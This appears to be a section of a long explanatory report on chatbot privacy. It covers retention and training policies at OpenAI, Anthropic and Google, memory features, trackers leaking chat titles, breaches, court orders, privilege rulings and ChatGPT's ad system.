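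Companies usually save conversations so that users can return to them. Regular ChatGPT chats, including archived ones, stay saved until the user deletes them, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Google deletes saved chats with its chatbot, Gemini, after 18 months by default. Users can change this to 3 months, 36 months or no limit, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

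A temporary chat stays out of the user's history, but the company still keeps it for a while. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Google keeps one for 72 hours. Neither company describes a way for users to prevent this. A temporary chat in ChatGPT can also draw on everything the chatbot remembers, unless the user chooses the unpersonalized version before sending the first message.

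Anthropic can keep conversations much longer if its automated systems flag them as violating its usage policy. It keeps the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. A message about unpaid rent shouldn't be flagged, though automated systems make mistakes.

### How a memory feature works

With a memory feature, the system around the model keeps notes about the user. When the user sends a new message, the system picks out the notes that seem relevant and adds them to the text the model reads. If the notes include "lost job, behind on rent", a user who asks for a week of dinners might get a cheap menu without mentioning money.

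The first version of ChatGPT's memory feature, launched in April 2024, kept a list of short entries, called saved memories, that ChatGPT wrote during conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 account of the feature's history, describes this version as relying on strong cues, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". That fits poorly with the audits of donated histories, which found that about 95% of entries were saved without such a request.

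In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that it calls dreaming, and in June 2026 it began rolling out a much more capable version. Without being prompted, the process combines information from many past conversations into an account of the user and revises it as new chats arrive. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile with sections such as work, hobbies and travel. When the user writes again, ChatGPT searches its memory for anything that could improve the answer.

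In OpenAI's own example of how much this can pick up, a user asks for help planning a few free days in Singapore, and ChatGPT builds the trip around their love of wildlife photography, their need for strong air conditioning to sleep and their dislike of cramped solo seating. Somebody might mention these details while planning an earlier trip and then forget having done so. Someone who has panic attacks might be glad not to explain them again every week, but they might also have mentioned them only once, while getting help with an email to their boss.

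Dreaming is partly a response to notes that go out of date, a problem that worried Zaman and Hoque in the case of the persistent cough. OpenAI gives the example of a memory that changes from "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". The new version is more accurate, but ChatGPT has still kept the fact. If a memory of a debt were updated the same way, it would still record that the user was once behind on rent, which might matter just as much to a future landlord.

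OpenAI evaluated how well the new system remembers by testing whether it carries useful facts forward, follows the user's preferences and stays current. The post reports no test of whether the system leaves out things people would rather it forgot, and doesn't explain how the process decides what to keep. OpenAI cut the computing power that dreaming needs to about a fifth, which let the company start extending it to free ChatGPT users.

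Users can turn off ChatGPT's memory, but this doesn't delete their past chats. If they turn memory on again, ChatGPT may form new memories from those chats. Even with memory off, some safety features may use limited context from earlier chats in rare, high-risk situations.

Gemini has a similar feature. Google warns that when it is on, Gemini may use sensitive information from a user's chats to personalize its answers.

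### Why a deleted chat can leave a memory behind

ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from the chats they came from. If a user who mentioned having panic attacks deletes that chat, the saved note "has panic attacks" can remain. Deleting only the note leaves the original chat, which ChatGPT can still use.

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* therefore tells users to delete both and then check anywhere else the information might appear, including the memory summary, archived chats, saved files and connected apps such as Gmail. For example, if ChatGPT saved an uploaded eviction notice separately, the file can remain after the user deletes the chat about it. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

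Two of the controls are easy to misread. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a subject, but doesn't delete the information at its source. A user who chose it for a miscarriage or a divorce might reasonably think the information was gone. The other is the memory summary, a page where users can read the information ChatGPT has about them. OpenAI says it may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary or derived from sources that it doesn't display individually, so ChatGPT may still have information that doesn't appear there.

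Google says that deleting a past chat stops Gemini from using it to personalize answers. But anything the user explicitly asked Gemini to save stays until they delete it separately.

### Who can read a conversation

Company staff or contractors may read a user's chats. OpenAI lists four reasons: investigating abuse or a security incident, helping a user who has asked for support, handling legal matters, and improving its models. Users can refuse only the last, by opting out of training. OpenAI restricts and logs this access, and advises people not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want anyone to review or use.

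Google sends some Gemini chats to reviewers, who judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones. Google then trains its models on the suggestions. Users can exclude future chats from this process by turning off the Keep activity setting, but reviewers may still see chats for safety reasons.

Before Google sends a chat to an outside reviewer, it disconnects the text from the user's account, so the reviewer sees a conversation without a name on it. This protects users, but it also limits what they can delete. Google says that when users delete their activity, it doesn't delete chats that outside reviewers have already seen, because those chats are no longer connected to an account. It keeps them for up to three years.

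OpenAI makes a similar exception. It deletes chats within 30 days of a user's request, but gives no time limit for chats it has already stripped of identifying details and unlinked from the account. A court order can also delay deletion. When a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats, OpenAI said the order didn't change users' choice about training.

### Three policies compared

The terms below apply to personal accounts. OpenAI's terms come from pages dated October to December 2026, Anthropic's from July 2026 and Google's from October 2026. Other companies set their own terms, so these entries are not a reliable guide to what Meta or a companion app does.

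| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training by default** | On | The user chooses, but training is allowed unless they turn it off | On while Keep activity is on |
| **How to refuse** | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Turn off model training in privacy settings | Turn off Keep activity |
| **Retention with training** | Until the user deletes the chat | Up to 5 years in training systems, without identifying details | 18 months by default |
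| **Retention without training** | Until the user deletes the chat | No 5-year training copy | 72 hours |
| **After deletion** | Up to 30 days, with exceptions for de-identified chats, security and law | Up to 30 days, or 2 years if flagged | Reviewed chats stay up to 3 years |
| **Human review** | For abuse, support, legal matters and training | Flagged chats can go to safety review | A subset, for quality and safety |
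| **Temporary chats** | No training, copy for up to 30 days | No training on incognito chats | No training, copy for 72 hours |
| **If the user sends feedback** | The whole chat may be used for training | Kept for 5 years | Up to 24 hours of chats, kept up to 3 years |

Terms.Law (2026), in an automated assessment from June, also found that Gemini saves chats and uses them for improvement by default.

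Users lose more features by opting out of training in Gemini than in ChatGPT. ChatGPT users can turn off training and keep their chat history, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. When Gemini users turn off Keep activity, Google keeps their chats for a much shorter time, but future chats no longer appear in their activity and some connected apps stop working. Google also notes that the Gemini settings don't control whether it turns chats into anonymized data to improve its services.

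A user who has opted out of training but gives a reply a thumbs-up permits OpenAI to train on the entire conversation. People may well be more likely to do this after a chat that comforted them than after a practical question. If so, the conversations OpenAI can use through this exception will tend to be ones that users had particular reason to keep private.

In an example of how the terms work in practice, the user sends the invented message about panic attacks and rent on March 1, 2027, with the default settings, and deletes the chat a week later.

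In ChatGPT, the chat disappears from the account immediately, and OpenAI should delete it from its systems by April 7. OpenAI may keep a copy if it has already removed the identifying details and separated the chat from the account. ChatGPT may also have added the job loss or the panic attacks to its memory during the first week, and that separately saved memory remains until the user deletes it.

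Gemini would have kept the chat until September 2028 if the user had done nothing. Deleting the chat removes it from the user's activity, but if Google sent it to an outside reviewer during that first week, a copy could remain until about March 2030, and the user has no obvious way to find out.

If the user had opened a temporary chat instead, OpenAI could have kept the message until March 31 and Google until March 4, and neither would have trained on it. Both companies give their strongest protections to people who choose a temporary chat before they type. That's difficult in a warm conversation, because people may not know at the start what they will end up confiding.

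### Changes to the terms

Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if users opted in. Its new terms allow training unless users opt out, according to Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025). If users opt out, Anthropic may still process chats that it has flagged for safety review or that users have reported through its feedback tools.

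Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents the change as giving users a choice. Existing users did have to make a selection in a pop-up window by October 8, 2025 to keep using Claude, but a default still strongly influences people who click through a pop-up to get back to what they were doing.

The change also introduced the five-year retention period for people who allow training. The 30-day period continued for everyone else, so agreeing can mean that Anthropic keeps a copy about 60 times as long. The longer period covers only new chats and old ones that users resume. Someone who adds one line to an old conversation about a parent's death may bring it under the new terms. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training.

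These main terms have since stayed much the same. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists a health data policy added in January 2026 for people in certain US states who connect outside health apps to Claude. In July 2026 the company added details about connected apps, identity checks and research studies, and repeated that users control whether it trains on their conversations. Another version took effect on September 10 and, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, mainly expanded the information for users in South Korea.

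OpenAI's promises about health conversations have changed. In January 2026, it introduced a separate health space in ChatGPT and said it didn't use conversations there to train its foundation models. In July, it opened a redesigned version to US users, who could connect their medical records and Apple Health data. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reported a clearer promise that OpenAI would not train on connected records or on conversations that used them, whatever training setting the user had chosen.

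By November 19, the promise not to train on health data covered only the records themselves. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) says the company may use conversations that refer to connected health data to improve its models and make ChatGPT a better health assistant, depending on the user's settings. The training setting is on by default for ordinary accounts. A lab result imported from a hospital would therefore stay out of training, but if the user asks ChatGPT whether that result explains their shaking hands, the question and answer could be used for training.

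The default for using the records seems to have loosened too. In July, ChatGPT asked for permission before using connected records in an answer. The current default, described in OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, is "Allow low-risk actions". Users who want ChatGPT to ask every time have to choose that option.

People who connected their records in July based on what OpenAI said then could easily have missed this. OpenAI does not explain in the notice or on the help page how it treats conversations that took place under the earlier promise. If users disconnect a hospital account, OpenAI deletes the imported data within 30 days, but anything from it that appeared in a chat stays until they delete the chat.

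### What training does to a disclosure

A company that trains on conversations normally filters them first, either by leaving some out or by masking parts of the ones it keeps. Anthropic says it uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. OpenAI built a model called Privacy Filter for this job. *Privacy Designed with Intelligence* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the model as detecting and masking personal information such as names and phone numbers. It is supposed to tell a famous scientist's biography from a private person's contact details.

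Masking works best on details that identify somebody directly. If the user had written their landlord's name and number, a good filter would replace both. But their message about panic attacks and unpaid rent contains no name, number or address, so a filter for identifiers might well leave it unchanged. Other details in a long conversation could then still help identify the user.

During training, one sentence among billions usually has a tiny effect on the model's weights. The model learns more about how people describe losing a job, or how a helpful reply might begin, than about any particular person.

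Sometimes, however, a model memorizes a passage and can repeat it. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data word for word. Some contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses, and a passage didn't have to appear in many documents to be memorized. The experiment shows that a company can't assume a model has kept only general patterns. But because GPT-2 was trained on public web pages, the experiment doesn't show how often today's chatbots could leak private chats.

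OpenAI says it trains its models not to retain personal information from user chats. Companies can train a model to refuse to repeat such information without removing it from the model, and outsiders find it hard to tell which has been done.

Removal is hard because the weights don't contain a separate entry for each conversation. In a very small example, a model has a single weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway toward each number in its training data. The first number is 8, so the weight moves to 4. The second is 6, so it moves to 5. The person who supplied the 8 then asks the company to remove it.

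The company can't just reverse the first step. Subtracting the 4 which that step added would take the model from 5 to 1, but a model that had never seen the 8 would have moved from 0 halfway to 6 and ended at 3. The first number changed where the second step started, so it affected every step that followed.

A large model has billions of weights, adjusted an enormous number of times in training, so the sure way to remove one conversation is to retrain the model without it. Researchers have developed methods, known as machine unlearning, to approximate this result with less computation, but it's difficult to verify that nothing remains. Anthropic says that if a user turns training off, it stops using their chats in future training, but the data stays in models it has already trained and in training runs already under way.

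For most people, the stored log is probably a more immediate risk than the trained model. The log holds their exact words, usually next to their name and email address, and anyone with access can search it. Getting those words out of a trained model would take effort and luck, and they might come without any sign of who wrote them. However, users who delete the log can't also remove what a finished model has learned from it.

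### Why companies want the conversations

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* argues that training on conversations makes models more accurate, more capable and safer, and helps the company understand what users need. Anthropic similarly says that chats help it detect scams and abuse without flagging harmless conversations, and improve later models' coding, analysis and reasoning. Google mentions learning which model best suits a particular question.

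Real conversations with frightened people may help a company improve how its chatbot responds to them, since invented examples might miss what such people say. But companies could get such conversations from volunteers, so this benefit doesn't show that they need to use the chats of everyone who hasn't objected.

The companies' treatment of business customers further weakens the argument. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on content from its business, education or health care products, though those customers can choose to share it. It does train on individuals' content by default, although a person writing about a breakdown may have as much to lose as a firm writing about a merger. The most likely explanation is that firms have more bargaining power, since their lawyers read the contract and they can take their business elsewhere.

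Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, led a 2025 study of the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. King and colleagues found that all six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default and that some kept them indefinitely. Under these policies, the companies could train on sensitive details that people disclose, including health information, and four appeared to include children's chats in their training data. The researchers often wrote "appear" because the policies left out essential information.

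King made the same complaint a year later in ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026), saying that outsiders don't really know what companies remove from conversations before training on them. Users can check whether the training setting is off, but not whether a filter removed a diagnosis they mentioned while it was on.

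## How conversations reach trackers, courts and strangers

A company's storage and training policies cover the copies it makes for itself. Conversations can also reach outsiders through tracking code on the chatbot's web page, a shared link, a badly protected database or a legal demand. Most chatbots that researchers have tested run tracking code during ordinary use. Breaches and court orders are much rarer, but one can expose millions of complete conversations.

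### How a chat's title reaches a tracker

Chatbot websites often contain third-party trackers such as Google Analytics and the Meta Pixel. Site owners install them to count visitors and check whether their ads work. Such a tracker might report the page title, which could be "Men's Running Shoes" on a shop's website but on a chatbot's website often summarizes what the user has just said.

Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2027), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, a paper for a 2027 security conference, traced how the summary gets out. With the invented message about panic attacks and unpaid rent, the steps would be:

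1. The user creates an account. A tracker's script reads the email address from the sign-up form and sends it to the company that runs the tracker.
2. The user types the message. The chatbot answers and generates a title for the chat history, perhaps "Panic attacks and overdue rent".
3. The site makes this the title of the web page, the text that shows on the browser tab.
4. The user does something that the tracker counts as a page view, such as returning to the chat later. The script then reads the title as ordinary page data.
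5. The script sends the title to the tracker's company with an identifier, usually from a cookie, a small file that lets the company recognize the same browser again.

If the company has already linked that identifier to the email address, it can connect the panic attacks to a named person. Some sites first convert the address into a hash, a string of characters computed from it. This gives little protection because the same address always produces the same hash. An advertising company that already knows the address can compute its hash and match the two.

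Some trackers collect more than the chat's title. Microsoft Clarity, which lets site owners replay a visitor's session, reads the text visible on the page and can capture the user's exact words before the chat has a title. You.com put the user's message into the page's web address, so any script that read the address also got the message.

In a follow-up test, Bekos and colleagues examined which actions triggered the leaks on nine platforms. Six sent the chat's title or the user's words to a tracker as soon as the tester submitted a message. All nine sent a title when the tester reopened an earlier chat. One of them, Writesonic, also sent a chat's title to Google Analytics when the tester deleted the chat.

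### How many chatbots do this

Bekos and colleagues tested 42 platforms between May 6 and May 20, 2026. Twenty-five were general chatbots and 17 specialized in education, law or health. Twenty-one platforms sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine of those also sent the user's exact words.

Thirteen of the leaking platforms were general chatbots. Eleven of them also sent the user's email address to a tracker, and in eight cases the same company received both the email address and the conversation data. Of these eight, Writesonic and You.com put both in the same request, and four sent them separately but with a shared identifier. The other two, Kimi and PolyBuzz, sent both to Google without a shared identifier, though Google might still have been able to match them by the user's IP address.

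More than 70% of the tracker traffic from the general chatbots went to Google, Microsoft, Meta and ByteDance, which created TikTok. Someone who spreads private questions across several chatbots may therefore still be sending parts of every question to the same few companies.

On Character AI and PolyBuzz, the leaked title was the name of the character the tester was talking to. The name reveals nothing the user typed, but choosing a romantic partner or therapist character can be private too.

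As a group, the health sites leaked the least. They made about 124 tracker requests per platform, and roughly 3% of those, or about 4, carried a title, a message or an email address. Education sites made 367 requests per platform, and 24%, or about 88, carried such data. But these averages depend heavily on individual sites. Bekos and colleagues list only one health service as leaking conversations, the companion mode of iAsk, which offers emotional support. It sent titles, exact words and unhashed email addresses to Google. One of the researchers' test messages to health sites was about anxiety and trouble sleeping, which people also discuss with companions.

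These results apply to a user who is fairly exposed to tracking. The team connected from the eastern United States, accepted all cookies and ran few sessions on each platform, so the findings don't show what happens when somebody refuses cookies or how often a typical user's chats leak.

Companies can fix the problem quickly. ChatGPT and Grok were among the 13 leaking general chatbots, but both removed the trackers before the follow-up test, so the team excluded them from that test. TheLawGPT changed its tracker's settings after the researchers reported the leak. Bekos and colleagues argue that much of the leakage is inadvertent, because sites use standard tracking tools without accounting for what a chat's title contains. Several of the platforms stated in their privacy notices that they did not share user data for targeted advertising.

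In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) had earlier tested 20 chatbots with one message, "pregnancy test near me". Seventeen shared some information with at least one outside company, and 15 shared the chat's web address or identifying number. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent Microsoft Clarity the message and readable parts of the reply. The testers also tried the private modes offered by seven of the chatbots, and they found no content or identity reaching an outside company.

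The test covered only one short exchange on each service, so private modes may not always work that well. The two studies also disagree about particular chatbots. Jazlan and colleagues found that Claude's page title passed a word from the user's message to an outside customer-support company, while Bekos and colleagues don't list Claude among the platforms that leaked. Differences in timing, test messages or definitions of a tracker could explain this.

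### What rejecting cookies changes

For *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues held scripted conversations about health with nine chatbots in May 2026. The team, based mostly at IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid, tested the websites of all nine and the Android apps of eight, and compared the results of accepting and rejecting cookies. Every service contacted at least one advertising or tracking company. Six websites and three apps sent out material derived from the conversation, such as its web address, its title or the user's words.

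*6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in the September 2026 version of the study, 80.8% of the outside services stayed active after optional cookies were rejected. This counts services the chatbots contacted, so it doesn't mean that 80.8% of conversation leaks continued. *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that trackers at four of the nine chatbots kept collecting data after a user clicked "reject". Paying for a subscription made no clear difference.

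The table combines these results with LeakyLM, the team's May 2026 report on four of the services, and MacSouverain's *Ton IA parle aux régies pub, coupe son micro* (2026), a French account of the full study. Datadog monitors website performance, and Intercom runs customer-support windows.

| Website | What it sent in the spring of 2026 | If the user rejected cookies |
|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT** | Chat address and title to Google Analytics, for free accounts | Continued |
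| **Claude** | Chat address and email to Intercom; activity data to 11 advertising and marketing services | Intercom continued, the rest stopped |
| **Grok** | Chat address and title to Google, Meta and TikTok | Meta and TikTok stopped; reports differ on Google |
| **Perplexity** | Chat address and email to Datadog | Continued |
| **Le Chat** | Chat address, title and email to Intercom | The site offered no way to refuse |

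LeakyLM found that Google Analytics received data from Grok whatever cookie choice the user made, but MacSouverain reports that refusing cookies stopped all such traffic for users' own chats. Grok may have changed between the tests. Both Grok and ChatGPT have since removed the trackers that Bekos and colleagues observed.

It also matters who receives the data. Intercom works for the chatbot company, which is less worrying than an advertising network building profiles. But it still received a customer's email address and the web address of each chat they opened, even if they never asked for support. Claude's website sent email addresses and chat web addresses to advertising services, but Anthropic had set it to leave out chat titles. LeakyLM bases this partly on the website's settings, because Anthropic's servers forward the data directly to those services, and neither researchers nor ad blockers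 can see that transfer.

Trackers in Android apps are harder to refuse, according to MacSouverain, because accepting the terms of use switches them on without a cookie banner. Zahn reports in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok* that Perplexity's app sent what users typed to Wingify, a testing service.

### When the link opens the chat

A chat's web address is most dangerous when anyone who has it can read the chat. In the spring of 2026, ChatGPT and Claude kept conversations private unless the user shared them. Grok's conversations were open by default to anyone with the address, and so were Perplexity's for users without an account. A company whose tracker received one of those addresses could have opened the whole conversation.

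The IMDEA researchers found no evidence that trackers did so. But they placed test links in Grok conversations, and Cornelißen reports that these links received 70 visits from 14 countries over the following hours and days. This suggests that some person or program had read the conversations, but it doesn't show who. Some of the visits could have come from Grok's own systems, since Perplexity's systems repeatedly opened test links placed in Perplexity chats.

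Sharing a Grok chat exposed even more. If somebody opened the shared page and accepted cookies, TikTok received an image of part of the conversation and the text of the latest question. In the published example, the question was about a biopsy result. Because this depended on the visitor's cookie choice, the person who wrote the question couldn't prevent it by rejecting cookies.

On April 17, 2026, the researchers told xAI, which makes Grok, about their findings. By September 10, xAI had not replied and the links were still public.

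### The tracker lawsuits

On March 31, 2026, an anonymous plaintiff sued over this in *Doe v. Perplexity AI*, a proposed class action that also names Meta and Google. Perplexity stopped sending chat addresses to Meta on April 3. LeakyLM says the change came before the team reported its own findings, and suggests that the lawsuit may have prompted it.

Two more class actions, *Lim v. OpenAI* and *Couture v. OpenAI*, followed in May. According to Bekos and colleagues, the complaints against both companies allege that trackers sent conversational context to outsiders as people used the chatbots. Bekos and colleagues cite only the complaints in all three cases, so these claims are users' allegations rather than court findings.

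The measurements should help plaintiffs show that data left these sites. Plaintiffs may find it harder to show that users didn't consent by accepting cookies or terms of service, or that a chat's title counts as part of a private communication. Plaintiffs won a similar case in August 2025, when a federal jury in San Francisco found Meta liable under California's eavesdropping law for collecting data from users of Flo, a period-tracking app.

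### Shared chats that strangers found

People share chats with a friend or colleague, and strangers sometimes find them. On all nine services in the IMDEA study, anyone with the link to a shared chat could open it without logging in.

In July 2025, Fast Company found nearly 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results, some about mental health and relationships. The users had pressed a share button and ticked a box to make the chat "discoverable", but many may not have realized that this let search engines list it. OpenAI removed the option within about a day and worked to get the pages out of search results. 404 Media later reported that a researcher had already collected nearly 100,000 shared chats.

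In August 2025, Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations, because pressing the share button created a page that search engines could read. Users didn't have to tick anything to allow this. Claude chats that users had shared through links they also created themselves appeared in Google Search in July 2026, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026).

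The Meta AI app, launched in April 2025, had a public feed called Discover. In June 2025, journalists found that people had posted medical questions, home addresses and details of court cases there, apparently without realizing that strangers could see them. The cause was again a share button, which led to a screen for publishing the chat. Many posts also showed a real name or a recognizable profile. Meta later added a clearer warning but has not published a count of accidental posts. Outsiders can't easily estimate the number because some people posted deliberately.

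In all of these cases, the user pressed a button, so people who never share chats avoid this kind of exposure. Those who do share can revoke a link later, but they can't delete copies others have saved.

### Breaches

Users can do much less about a breach, which depends on how well a company protects its servers. Companion apps are particularly worrying because many come from small firms and their users may discuss sex and loneliness for months.

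In September 2024, a hacker broke into Muah.AI, a site for creating romantic and sexual AI companions. Have I Been Pwned, a website that tracks breaches, counted 1.9 million email addresses in the stolen data, along with prompts describing users' sexual fantasies. The hacker told 404 Media that the site was poorly built and easy to break into. Many of the addresses contained real names, so anyone with the data could link some of these fantasies to identifiable people.

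In 2025, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, two companion apps from a single Hong Kong developer, exposed more than 43 million messages and over 600,000 images and videos from about 400,000 users. Researchers at the news site Cybernews found that the developer had left a server that handled messages open, with no password, to anyone who knew its address. The server didn't hold names or email addresses, but it did hold IP addresses and device identifiers. The developer closed the server after Cybernews reported the problem. There is no public evidence of how many other people had found it first.

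The company behind Chat & Ask AI, a general assistant app built on other companies' models, made a similar mistake. In early 2026, 404 Media reported that the company's misconfigured database had let a researcher access about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. Users had asked the app about suicide and drugs, among other things. People who chose the app for the well-known model behind it were still relying on the app maker's security.

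| Made public | Service | Records | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Muah.AI | 1.9 million email addresses, plus prompts | A hacker broke in |
| June 2025 | Meta AI | No published total | Users posted chats to a public feed |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT | Nearly 4,500 found at first, nearly 100,000 collected | An option to make shared chats searchable |
| August 2025 | Grok | More than 370,000 chats | Shared pages were open to search engines |
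| October 2025 | Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat | 43 million messages | A server with no password |
| Early 2026 | Chat & Ask AI | About 300 million messages | A misconfigured database |
| July 2026 | Claude | No count in Tech Times UK | Shared pages appeared in Google Search |

The numbers measure different things and can't be used to rank the harm. A list linking email addresses to sexual fantasies could do more damage than a far larger set of messages that nobody can trace to a person. The figures for the two open databases show how much data could have been taken, which may be much more than anyone took.

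### The New York Times case

Courts can also reach the conversations of people who aren't involved in a dispute. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. The newspaper and other publishers wanted to see whether ChatGPT had reproduced their articles for users, and worried that OpenAI was deleting the evidence.

On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including those it would normally have deleted at a user's request. The order covered free and individual paid accounts, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu. Someone who told ChatGPT about a miscarriage and deleted the chat that June would have expected it to disappear within 30 days, but OpenAI had to keep a copy. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025, though it still had to keep the logs it had already set aside.

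OpenAI at first had only to preserve the logs, but in November 2025 Wang ordered it to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that nearly all of them had nothing to do with the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026.

A court order limits who can see the sample and what they can do with it, so this exposure is much narrower than a public leak. Removing names and addresses also helps protect users, though not completely. The people who wrote these chats weren't parties to the case, and most had no practical way to object.

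An order covering millions of strangers' chats is unusual. Lawyers more often seek the chats of one person who is involved in a case.

### Requests from police and opposing lawyers

Few cases of chatbot logs reaching court are publicly known so far. The Washington Post found a dozen legal proceedings in which logs appeared in public court records over a recent two-year period, according to Tech Times UK. In many, investigators or lawyers had taken the text from the user's own device, so a stricter retention policy at the chatbot company might have made no difference.

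Police can also request user data from the company. OpenAI says it requires a search warrant or its equivalent to hand over the content of chats. For the second half of 2024, it reported 71 government requests for user data and disclosed information from 132 accounts. In October 2025, Forbes described what it believed was the first known US warrant asking OpenAI to identify someone from their prompts. Federal agents were investigating a child abuse website, and a suspect had told an undercover agent what he had asked ChatGPT.

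The current numbers are probably higher than these counts. Courts often seal warrants, many civil cases settle before anything becomes public, and the OpenAI figures are two years old. But even if the true numbers were a hundred times higher, the people affected would be a tiny share of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. Someone going through a divorce, a lawsuit or a criminal investigation faces a much greater risk than the average user.

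In a survey by DuckDuckGo, which sells privacy tools, 75% of respondents didn't know or weren't sure that law enforcement can subpoena chatbot conversations.

### Are AI chats privileged?

A legal privilege lets someone refuse to reveal certain communications, even ones relevant to a case. Two US rulings from February 10, 2026 reached different results for people who had used chatbots to prepare for court.

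In *United States v. Heppner*, a businessman charged with fraud had used Claude to work through his possible defenses, and the FBI seized 31 documents recording those exchanges. Judge Jed Rakoff in New York ruled that prosecutors could use them. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communication with a lawyer to get legal advice, and Claude is not a lawyer. Rakoff also reasoned that the defendant couldn't expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect chats and disclose them to the authorities.

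In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti in Michigan refused to make a woman representing herself in an employment lawsuit hand over records of how she had used ChatGPT in the case. He applied the work-product doctrine, which protects material people prepare for litigation. People generally lose this protection only if they reveal the material to their opponent or make it likely that the opponent will get it. The judge treated ChatGPT as a tool rather than a person, so typing into it didn't count as revealing anything to the other side.

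The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Heppner also claimed work-product protection, but he had lawyers, and they hadn't told him to use Claude. Rakoff suggested that the result might have been different if they had. Both rulings come from trial courts, so other judges don't have to follow them.

Neither case concerned emotional support. US federal courts have protected conversations with licensed psychotherapists since a Supreme Court decision in 1996, but most chatbots used for comfort don't involve a licensed psychotherapist. If the invented user ended up in court over the unpaid rent, the landlord's lawyer could ask for the message about panic attacks. The user could object that the message was irrelevant or the request too broad, but probably could not claim that the message was privileged.

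## How advertising uses conversations, and the incentive it creates

Advertising systems use private conversations every day, usually without anyone outside the company reading them, while courts and hackers obtain them only occasionally. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, and by October its ad program covered 89 countries. A company that earns money this way benefits when people talk more and explain themselves more fully, which could give it a reason to make its chatbot warm.

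### From a message to an ad

On October 21, 2026, OpenAI's *Engineering* page added an account of how the company built its ad system. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes the steps. Suppose somebody on the free plan asks for help choosing a mattress for under $400:

1. The system turns the context of the conversation into search queries, perhaps "cheap double mattress". It also turns it into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, so that similar texts get similar numbers.
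2. It uses these to search an index for ads that might match.
3. A language model trained for the job interprets the chat and nominates candidates of its own. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes it as working out intent over several turns, so a budget that the user mentioned five messages earlier could count.
4. Other software checks each candidate's eligibility, relevance and likely engagement. It also applies policy rules, advertisers' targeting choices and their budgets.
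5. An auction, rather than the language model, settles the placement and the price.
6. A last check drops ads that seem inappropriate or arrive too late. Another model writes a neutral introduction, and the ad appears below ChatGPT's answer.

The ad services run on separate models and code from the ones that write the answer. By default, ChatGPT can't even see the ad.

Advertisers can supply "context hints" describing conversations where their product might be relevant, but the hints don't guarantee a match. OpenAI's system writes the queries used to match ads, and advertisers can't see those queries, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*.

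OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, a guide for advertisers, calls the auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". It suggests that advertisers who pay per click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5. OpenAI's guide gives no formula, but a common version multiplies each bid by a relevance score. In an invented example, a furniture chain bids $5 and scores 0.4 for relevance, while a budget mattress shop bids $3 and scores 0.9:

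Chain: 5 × 0.4 = 2.0

Mattress shop: 3 × 0.9 = 2.7

The mattress shop wins despite its lower bid. It pays about $2.22 per click (2.0 ÷ 0.9), just enough to stay ahead of the chain. In this system, a company can earn more if it knows more about what users want, because it can find ads that they are more likely to click and that advertisers will pay more to show.

### What advertisers learn and what users can turn off

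Ads can appear on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans, but not on Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise or Edu accounts. OpenAI doesn't show them in temporary chats or to users it identifies as under 18. Free users can remove ads if they accept fewer messages and lose some features. The ads therefore reach people who pay little or nothing. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), a large-scale analysis for the Brookings Institution, examines this group.

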